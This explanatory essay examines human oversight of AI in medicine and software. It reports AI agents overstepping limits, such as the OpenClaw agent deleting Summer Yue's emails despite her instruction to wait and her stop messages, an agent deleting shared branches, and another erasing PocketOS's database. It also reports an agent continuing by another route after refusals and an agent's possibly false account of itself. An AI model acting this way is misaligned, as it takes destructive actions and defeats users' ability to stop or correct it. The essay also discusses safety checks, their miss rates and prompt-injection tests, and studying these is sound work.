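A doctor who classifies heart sounds can judge the sound for herself, but a doctor who edits an AI-drafted message starts from the AI's text and has to make a deliberate effort to think about the patient independently. Many American clinics have a patient portal, a website where patients write to their doctors. By 2025, more than 100 health systems were using generative AI to help with the replies.

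That year Biro and colleagues published *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, a simulation with 20 practising primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area. Each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients and edited them before "sending". Four of the drafts contained a serious error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill within days.

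In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors each reviewed four faulty drafts and on average missed two thirds of them, or about 53 of 80 in total. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five caught the one about a child. One doctor caught all four. In the survey that followed, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use.

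For each of the four faulty drafts, between 35% and 45% of the doctors, at most nine people, sent the text unchanged. At least 13 doctors missed the error in each draft, so at least four edited the text but left the error in. A log that recorded only whether a doctor had changed the draft would have shown these doctors as active reviewers. To find out whether they had corrected the error, a clinic would have to compare the versions and check the final text against the patient's message.

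These doctors were free to correct any error they noticed, so most of the failures must have been failures to notice. In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, many participants had the right answer and gave it up. The two problems need different remedies, because telling a doctor how reliable the AI currently is may help her keep a sound judgment but won't help if she never formed one.

Proofreading is also a poor way to find an omission. The reply about a stomach bug may have read well to anyone who had not first asked what could be wrong with the child. A clinic could reasonably leave the misspelled name to software, since an automatic check against a list of medicines might have caught it. In a case like the child's, the clinic could show the doctor the patient's message alone and ask how urgent it is before revealing the draft. This is another form of cognitive forcing, and the heart-sound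 results are a reason not to assume it works. It might do better here because the doctors had not thought of the diagnosis, but it would need testing.

The study was small, and doctors may read more carefully when the patient is real. They may also read less carefully, because they have other work waiting and probably fewer than 22% of the drafts in daily use contain a serious error. Evidence from actual clinics is mixed. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, doctors in real pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. This suggests that doctors in practice are far from passive, but the simulation showed that they can edit a message without correcting its errors.

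The same review found that the drafts tended to be longer than the doctors' own replies and measured time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports the finding in its title from a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. A doctor who reads the patient's message, decides what to answer and then checks a long draft against that decision may save no time. Because clinics buy the tool to save time, they have a motive to hope that she skips one of these steps.

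### The Swedish mammography trial

In breast cancer screening, by contrast, doctors and AI together did better than doctors alone in real care. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a Swedish trial that, between April 2021 and December 2022, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI.

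In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, the AI first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

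Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That is a drop from 2 readings per examination to an average of 1.12. If each examination had either one or two readers, we can estimate that 12% of them, or about one in eight, had a second reader.

To judge the quality of the reading, the researchers followed the women for about two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This count is the closest available measure of screening errors that went undetected, although some of the tumours may have been too small to see at the time.

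| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The sensitivity follows from the first two rows, since 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) is about 80.5%. It improved mainly because screening with AI found about 75 more cancers than screening without it. There were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that chance could explain. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%.

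Most of the additional cancers, then, would otherwise have come to light later, or perhaps never. Finding a tumour that would never have harmed the woman does her no good. But *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes most of the additional cancers as small and invasive, with no spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. Another reason for optimism is that Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to remain harmless.

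### What the radiologists had that the other doctors lacked

An earlier experiment found strong automation bias among radiologists, so they can't be assumed to resist it better than other doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

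Skill therefore offers only partial protection. The Swedish radiologists were also doing their daily work, whereas only 17% of the participants in the heart-sound experiment had ever used digital recordings to listen to hearts, and on average they rated their own listening skill at the middle of a five-point scale. People who are unsure of what they hear have little basis for disagreeing with a machine that is supposedly right 96% of the time.

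A less flattering explanation is that the AI in the Swedish trial was mostly right, whereas the other experiments deliberately gave doctors wrong outputs and counted how many they caught. The trial measured how well the radiologists and the AI performed together under those conditions, and it provides little evidence of what the radiologists would have done if the AI had begun to fail. Some of the 82 or so interval cancers in the AI group may be tumours that a radiologist passed over because the AI's score was low.

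Still, the trial's design made the AI's mistakes less harmful. If the AI gave a cancer a low score, a radiologist read the mammogram anyway. If it gave a healthy woman a 10, the immediate consequence was a second reading. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI proposed a diagnosis, so a participant who accepted a wrong proposal made a wrong diagnosis.

The score also directed attention to where it was most likely to be useful. In the cohort that *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* analyses, the version of the software used in Sweden gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found by screening. A clinic could therefore have two people look at most of those cancers by assigning second readers to the highest scores. It couldn't safely remove the first reader from the lower-scoring exams, because they included the other 13%. The top score also went to only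 45% of the interval cancers.

The radiologists in Sweden had the AI's help on screen, so its errors could influence theirs, and two radiologists who saw the same marks were not wholly independent of each other. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result and the AI acted as a third reader. If its score passed a set threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers together did better than the usual two. Because the radiologists record their findings before seeing the AI's result, it can't lead them to drop a correct finding at that stage, although the discussion still may. This design still needs two radiologists to read every mammogram, so a clinic short of radiologists would presumably prefer the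 Swedish one.

### When the AI is the better judge

So far, doctors who overrode the AI have mostly been right to do so, but participants in the first block of the heart-sound experiment were mostly wrong. The AI alone was right about nine recordings in ten, and participants with its help were right about 8.1. They must have rejected between about 0.9 of the nine correct recommendations, if they never caught the AI's single error, and about 1.9, if they always caught it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight: the doctor and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the doctor alone. On average, results in the first block did not meet the first standard, and results in the later blocks did not meet the second.

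This pattern was already familiar. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when the person was the better judge, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was. The systems in those experiments are now old, and AI has since become the better judge of many more things.

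Microsoft published results for its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or system being tested starts with little information and decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A language model that holds the case file reveals the answers, according to an earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of the cases. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

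The physicians were generalists working alone, as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out, and a team of specialists would probably have done better. The comparison also does not measure the effect of overriding the AI, because nobody reviewed its diagnoses. But letting physicians who are right 36% of the time correct an AI that is right 83% of the time is clearly risky. The headline of Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) implies that physicians will eventually make the AI's results worse.

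The terms of the escaped-error formula show how strict the condition is. If *s* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, her overrides raise accuracy only when

*e · d · a* > (1 − *e*) · *s*.

Suppose a doctor corrects one third of the AI's errors, about the rate in the message study. If the AI is wrong in 17% of cases, her review reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly changes less than about 7% of its correct diagnoses. That limit falls as the AI becomes more accurate, to 1.4% if it is wrong in 4% of cases and 0.3% if it is wrong in 1%. To correct a wrong diagnosis, she has to both recognize the error and find the right answer among hundreds of possibilities.

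In October 2026 the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected to claims that AI is better informed than doctors, saying that such claims diminish physicians' expertise (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). Apart from the question of status, a good reply to the argument from accuracy is partly that some errors are worse than others, as with the benefits letters. Suppose that the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and that a doctor corrects a third of those errors but spoils 2% of the correct outputs. She lowers the accuracy from 99% to about 97.4%, but still does more good than harm if the errors she removes are, on average, more than six times as serious as the ones she adds. For example, sending a child with ketoacidosis to hospital in time matters more than avoiding a great many unnecessary phone calls to children with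 a stomach bug.

A clinician may also know something the system doesn't. She may see that a child is drowsy and breathing fast, or remember that a patient always plays down her pain. In Microsoft's test every fact came from the case file, so the physicians couldn't use such knowledge, and the scores are weak evidence about cases that depend on it.

This defends some overrides much better than others. A doctor who has examined the patient and found something that isn't in the record has good grounds to overrule even a very accurate AI. If she has only the same recording or file as the AI, her disagreement is weaker evidence that it is wrong, and getting a second reader, as in Sweden, seems better than overriding it immediately. The software could prompt her to say which situation she is in and to write down what she saw. Her note would correct the patient's record as well as the diagnosis,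 and would let the hospital check later whether such overrides were right.

Access to better evidence also does not guarantee that a doctor will use it. In the message study, 15 of the 20 doctors overlooked the signs of ketoacidosis. Researchers can measure how often a clinician's extra knowledge changes the diagnosis. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO, while physicians assess them independently. If the researchers also record what information each physician had that the system lacked, they could find out when the physician's diagnosis should override the system's.

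## Coding agents: approving commands one at a time

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps by reading files, editing code and running commands on the programmer's computer. Because the agent acts as it works, the programmer often can't review its actions before they take effect. Many agents ask for permission before they act, which can mean dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the agent Claude Code, tested how well people review these requests and found that they did poorly. In August 2026, it made an automated check the default for its individual and team subscribers (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

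### What a permission prompt asks

Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete the old build files in her project and recompile it. The agent chooses the command `make clean && make`, then pauses and shows it to her in a prompt. She can allow it once, tell the agent to stop asking about such commands, or refuse. If she allows the command, it runs immediately.

The command comes from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), in which an agent proposes it in two different workspaces after the same request. The paper argues that anyone approving a command has to determine what it will do to this workspace and whether that falls within what the user asked for. The text of the command doesn't provide either answer. `make` follows instructions stored in a file in the project, so "clean" deletes whatever that file specifies. In one project that may be a folder of temporary files, and in another it may include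 the only copy of her test data. To tell the difference, she would have to open the file, understand it, and know which folders matter and whether anyone has backed them up.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. A prompt to run a short setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

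Reading more carefully helps only if the approval prompt contains the necessary information. *Shall We Approve?* also tested AI approvers on dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless one that had the same request and the same command. Approvers that relied on text blocked both. Approvers that used the command's observed effects allowed less harm and raised fewer false alarms. Listing the files a command would change should help people for the same reason.

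It is also unclear what a refusal covers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One interviewee had refused several requests while fixing a bug, then noticed that the agent had stopped asking and was continuing another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Finding a harmless alternative is often the right response to a refusal, but a refuse button can't convey whether the developer means "don't open my password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password". The refusal overrides only one action, so the developer may have to halt the agent to stop it from pursuing the same end another way.

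### Approval fatigue

Most commands are harmless, so people get used to clicking "allow". Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the company's figure was 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, just as it didn't for the police officers who used Viogén.

Users' settings are better evidence that many have given up reviewing commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that amount to nearly the same thing. At some point, 62% of users had turned on the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter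 of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed. Some developers may therefore never see most of the commands their company relies on them to approve.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said agents lose their speed advantage if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

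### One dangerous command among many

To measure whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

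Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic tested its automated check, auto mode, on the same commands. In auto mode, a separate AI model reviews the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After repeated blocks, the user goes back to approving commands manually. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did no worse in long sessions than in short ones.

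Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. The other numbers in this table follow from those.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. As with the two reviewers of a biometric match, the second safeguard worked least well on the cases the first had missed, presumably because some dangerous commands are hard for both people and software to recognise.

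### How far to trust the result

The testers had nothing at stake, since they were working on someone else's code in an environment built for the study, so a tester who noticed the danger may have clicked "allow" anyway. The 13.6% is the product *d·a* in the escaped-error formula, and the experiment doesn't show how often testers missed the danger and how often they noticed it but didn't act. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and real dangerous commands are often less obvious than the planted ones. To match the check, people would have to refuse more than six times as often on real projects as they did in the study. This seems unlikely for routine work, though not for someone who knows she is about to change a database of customers' records.

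Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the result can't show whether one tester in seven is reliably careful or every tester is careful one time in seven. This matters to employers, who could assign risky work to the careful people only in the first case. Planting several dangerous commands per person would distinguish the two cases. It would also help explain the fall from 17% to 5%, which may be due to fatigue but could partly reflect differences between the people who reach 50 prompts and those who don't.

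Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, even though a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In an earlier article, Anthropic reported that an older version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes in that article that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

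The company's evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the comparison leaves out sessions that weren't flagged.

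Anthropic also commissioned an outside test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models when the check was on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models with no check and no approval prompts, so the test mainly shows that the models themselves resisted these attacks.

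The independent developer Simon Willison accepts that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't make them safe. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he nevertheless points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the check missed and asks for more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

If an agent proposes ten dangerous commands over a year and the check has an independent 11% chance of missing each one, the chance that it blocks all ten is 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%. A miss that affects only a scratch file hardly matters, but one that affects a system customers depend on does. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning live systems. That advice may make sense even though people in the experiment missed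 six out of seven dangerous commands. A developer who sees three prompts a day, all about live systems, may read them better than one who sees 200 about everything, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Approving plans instead of steps

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to ask users to approve larger pieces of work. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users also seem to prefer making decisions about the plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, estimates that users make about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, but 20% of execution decisions, such as which commands to run.

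The 39% is better evidence that people engage with plans than the 97% is that they engage with prompts. But people who engage with plans may still miss dangerous ones. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, or because reading it made her realize she wants something else. Plans also contain more to disagree with than single commands. A fair comparison would require planting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many people notice it.

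Even a careful review of the plan can't catch an error that arises only when the agent carries it out. In one example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a project. The agent deleted branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The user would probably have approved a plan with that wording, and the mistake became visible only in the command.

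Developers nevertheless tend to treat the plan as a record of what happened. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. They set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results, but rarely watched the agent as it worked. During review, several took the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A developer who approves a plan and then uses it to judge the result never examines the steps in between. Tests don't replace that examination, because the code may pass all of them even after the agent has deleted something it shouldn't have.

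Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the 17 gave their agents small tasks, which makes it more reasonable not to watch them. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but developers who take them can still miss a deleted file.

Two experiments that Salerno and colleagues describe suggest that the timing of a decision matters as well as its size. In one, by Zhou and colleagues, 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points rather than only at the end, since an early error can spoil everything after it. In the other, by Yan, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some wrote standing rules in advance, but these blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model. Participants had set most of their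 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision to a busier moment, and they then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked.

### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users tend to move from approving steps to watching the work, or from being in the loop to being on the loop. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let the agent proceed without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

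Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users let the agent run and interrupt it when it goes wrong, instead of approving every step. This is plausible, but experienced users may also set longer tasks, which leave more time for interruptions. The two figures also don't show whether the extra interruptions make up for the missing approvals.

People seem to interrupt coding agents more often to correct their work than to prevent harm. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers. About 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 51% because it had changed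 more than they asked, and 34% because of a risky or destructive command.

Interrupting works well when an agent has misunderstood the task, because it may spend half an hour building the wrong feature, but it works badly when a command deletes a folder in less than a second. Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. But an agent asks only when it recognizes that it needs an answer, and the agent that cleaned up the wrong branches presumably didn't.

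Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions therefore looks better for keeping an agent on the right task, since people engage with plans and can stop a long detour. There is no sign that this helps them catch a single destructive command. Catching one requires checking each action, which people do badly when there are hundreds. Limiting what the agent can reach and making its actions reversible also helps, because a missed command then does less damage.

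### Reviewing the code but not the actions

Many programmers review an agent's code as carefully as they review each other's, but the habit doesn't seem to carry over to commands. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference could easily be chance. An agent that reads a file of passwords or sends data to an outside service may leave no trace in the code, so even a flawless code review could miss it. Only 20% of the developers kept or audited logs of their agents' actions.

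Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The figures are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can be sensible. Still, warning people about incidents seems unlikely to be enough to make them review actions more carefully.

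Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed between two versions of a file, were an exception. They less often approved four sensitive types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but careful people may also be more likely to read both diffs and approval prompts. Asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, 66% of those who answered wanted more reliable work, and 59% wanted agents whose actions they could limit, see or undo. One developer asked for "a persistent, reviewable action log".

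Better tools leave some problems unsolved, as the three-month study of university tutors reviewing an AI learning assistant shows. Like people supervising coding agents, the tutors had to read a lot of similar material, and they found it tedious. Faas and colleagues added six features to the interface. The tutors most valued a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. But they kept giving contradictory feedback, sometimes objecting in one conversation to what they had wanted in another, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. The researchers concluded that an interface can't make up for the lack of a standard, though it can display one that already exists.

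Software teams, too, appear to lack a common standard for how closely to supervise agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while the type of work, such as documentation or security, explained about 2%. A team could set a standard by agreeing which actions an agent may take freely, which need approval and which it may never take.

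### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents also does damage that lasts longer than fatigue. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who delegates her programming practises it less, so she gradually loses the skill she needs to recognize bad code or a dangerous command. A beginner may never acquire it. Because the agent seldom needs help, both also lose track of what it is doing, and then have to take over suddenly when a task is too hard for it. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 for the operators of automated plants.

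They add that poor oversight could make the next generation of agents harder to oversee. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training will favour such summaries, even if no one intends it. Salerno and colleagues have a related worry about tools that learn a user's preferences from past approvals, since a hundred clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than preference.

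Evidence of lasting skill loss among people who supervise coding agents is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of other kinds of automation and of tasks such as writing essays with AI, and on developers' own accounts. The drop in refusals that Anthropic measured happened within single sessions, so it is a sign of fatigue or habit and doesn't show that anyone lost skill. The loop through training is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential".

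There is better evidence that skill matters. Anthropic looked at sessions that had run into trouble, such as errors or failed tests. Of these sessions, 15% still ended in a verified success when the user seemed to be an expert in the task, compared with 4% when the user seemed to be a novice. Novices also abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without any code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. An AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which may exaggerate the link between them. On a looser measure that counts partial success, novices did much worse than everyone else, while intermediate users did about as well as experts. If the same is true of oversight, it is less worrying for experts to lose a little skill than for beginners never to develop it.

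Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do some of the work without AI, take breaks, rotate between tasks and sometimes record their own view before they see the agent's. Recording a view first didn't help the doctors who listened to heart sounds, so a company should test this practice before relying on it. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas with an agent she has to foresee the effects of the actions she authorizes. They agree that better tools would help, but an interface can't make a reviewer rested or expert.

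Anthropic argues for automating routine approvals because of the same fatigue, which doesn't affect its automated check. According to The Decoder, when the company published the February data, it warned that rules requiring manual approval of every action add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It also says users of auto mode on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes for review, although the keenest users may have adopted it first.

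The better argument for automation is that it lets developers concentrate on the few actions most likely to be dangerous. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of which is dangerous. Approving them all at ten seconds each would take a developer nearly three hours, and if she did as well as the testers, she would probably miss the dangerous one. An automated check that blocks 0.4% of the harmless actions and 89% of the dangerous ones would stop about four harmless actions and most likely the dangerous one. If it referred these to her, she could spend five minutes on each and finish in under half an hour. This is a rough estimate, because the two rates come from different versions of the check and different kinds of command, but she would have far less to read even if the false-alarm rate were several times higher.

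The developer could also supply something that the check lacks, because she knows what she meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't obviously include permission to overwrite its history. The check could refer the command to her whenever her consent is in doubt, but she would then see more prompts.

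Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks that save people's attention for decisions that need judgment, so they agree with Anthropic more than the papers' titles suggest. But Anthropic counts the prompts a developer no longer sees as time saved, while on Mitchell and colleagues' view she may also be losing practice, and a year later she may no longer recognize the one dangerous command among the five that reach her. Her employer could test this by occasionally adding a harmless imitation of a dangerous command and tracking how often she catches it over several months. If she starts catching fewer, bringing back the routine prompts would probably not help, since people paid so little attention to them, but spending time programming without the agent might.

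## Two agents that deleted data: stopping and undoing

A developer who overlooks a dangerous command may still be able to stop the agent or repair the damage. In February 2026, Summer Yue could not use her phone to stop an agent that was deleting emails from her inbox. In April, another agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company, too quickly for anyone to intervene.

### Summer Yue's inbox

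Yue was director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Hers ran on a Mac mini desktop computer and could read and delete her email.

On 23 February the developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her account and one of her screenshots. Yue had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. On her real one, the agent began running commands to delete emails in bulk, including one meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She ran to the Mac mini and ended the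 process there.

The screenshot supports Yue's account of the commands and the times of her messages, but the only source for the rest is Yue herself. TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened, according to its report, *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*. The extent of the damage is also unclear. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. Many email services keep trashed messages for some weeks, so she may have recovered any deleted emails.

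### How an instruction disappears

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's window holds the user's instructions along with every command and its result. When the window is nearly full, the software replaces this history with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue believes her large inbox triggered compaction and that the summary left out her instruction.

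Gizmodo reports that the agent later told Yue it remembered the instruction and had violated it, which doesn't fit this explanation neatly. The agent may have found the instruction in a stored transcript, or Yue may have repeated it by then. The agent's account may also be false, since language models readily produce plausible accounts of their own behaviour. Only the summary itself could show whether the instruction had been left out.

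An experiment modelled on the incident suggests that her explanation is at least plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when it received a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the compaction summary had lost the instruction to wait, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary had kept it.

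Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the violations to 13 in 100. Some violations may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam.

Wang and colleagues used a fairly small model for the inbox, but larger ones lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from earlier in the year on long programming tasks. One task came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of them, and the tenth omitted about two. In records of real sessions, summaries were about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work and what to leave alone as they were to drop descriptions of what to build.

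The loss is hard to notice because the agent may still do its task just as well. More frequent compaction did not measurably change scores for the two models with the largest context windows. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its files to recover its progress, but the user's rule may exist only in the conversation.

One remedy is to store such rules separately and add them to every summary. When Wang and colleagues did this, more than 90% of the rules survived, compared with an average of 17% under ordinary compaction. But the model still has to follow the rules, and in their tests it chose the permitted option 93–96% of the time, which is not reliable enough for managing someone's inbox.

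### Stopping an agent without its cooperation

If a message from Yue matched OpenClaw's list of stop phrases, the program that runs the agent would end the task itself. Otherwise, the model would receive the message as more text to read.

According to OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the list of stop phrases had previously contained only the command "/stop" and six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. A message had to consist of one of these and nothing else, and even an added exclamation mark could prevent a match. None of Yue's messages qualified. Her posts don't establish whether her version worked this way. If it did, "stop" alone would probably have ended the run, while "STOP OPENCLAW" would have reached the agent only as a request.

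OpenClaw (2026) added all three of her phrases in its release 2026.2.24, along with stop words in several other languages. This is sensible, but a frightened user may still write something else, such as "leave my emails alone". According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the current default is to pass such a message to the model before its next step, without interrupting a command that is already running. In some other settings, the message waits until the whole task is finished.

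A more dependable stop acts on something other than the model's reading of a message.

| Way of stopping | What it does | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | Gives the model new text to read | The model may ignore or misunderstand it |
| Recognized stop command | Makes the controlling program end the run | Unlisted wording, or processes still running in the background |
| Ending the process on the machine | Shuts down the agent's program | Requests that other services have already accepted |
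| Withdrawing the credential | Makes the email or cloud service refuse further requests | Other credentials the agent holds |
| Cutting the network connection | Prevents new requests to outside services | Damage to files on the same machine |

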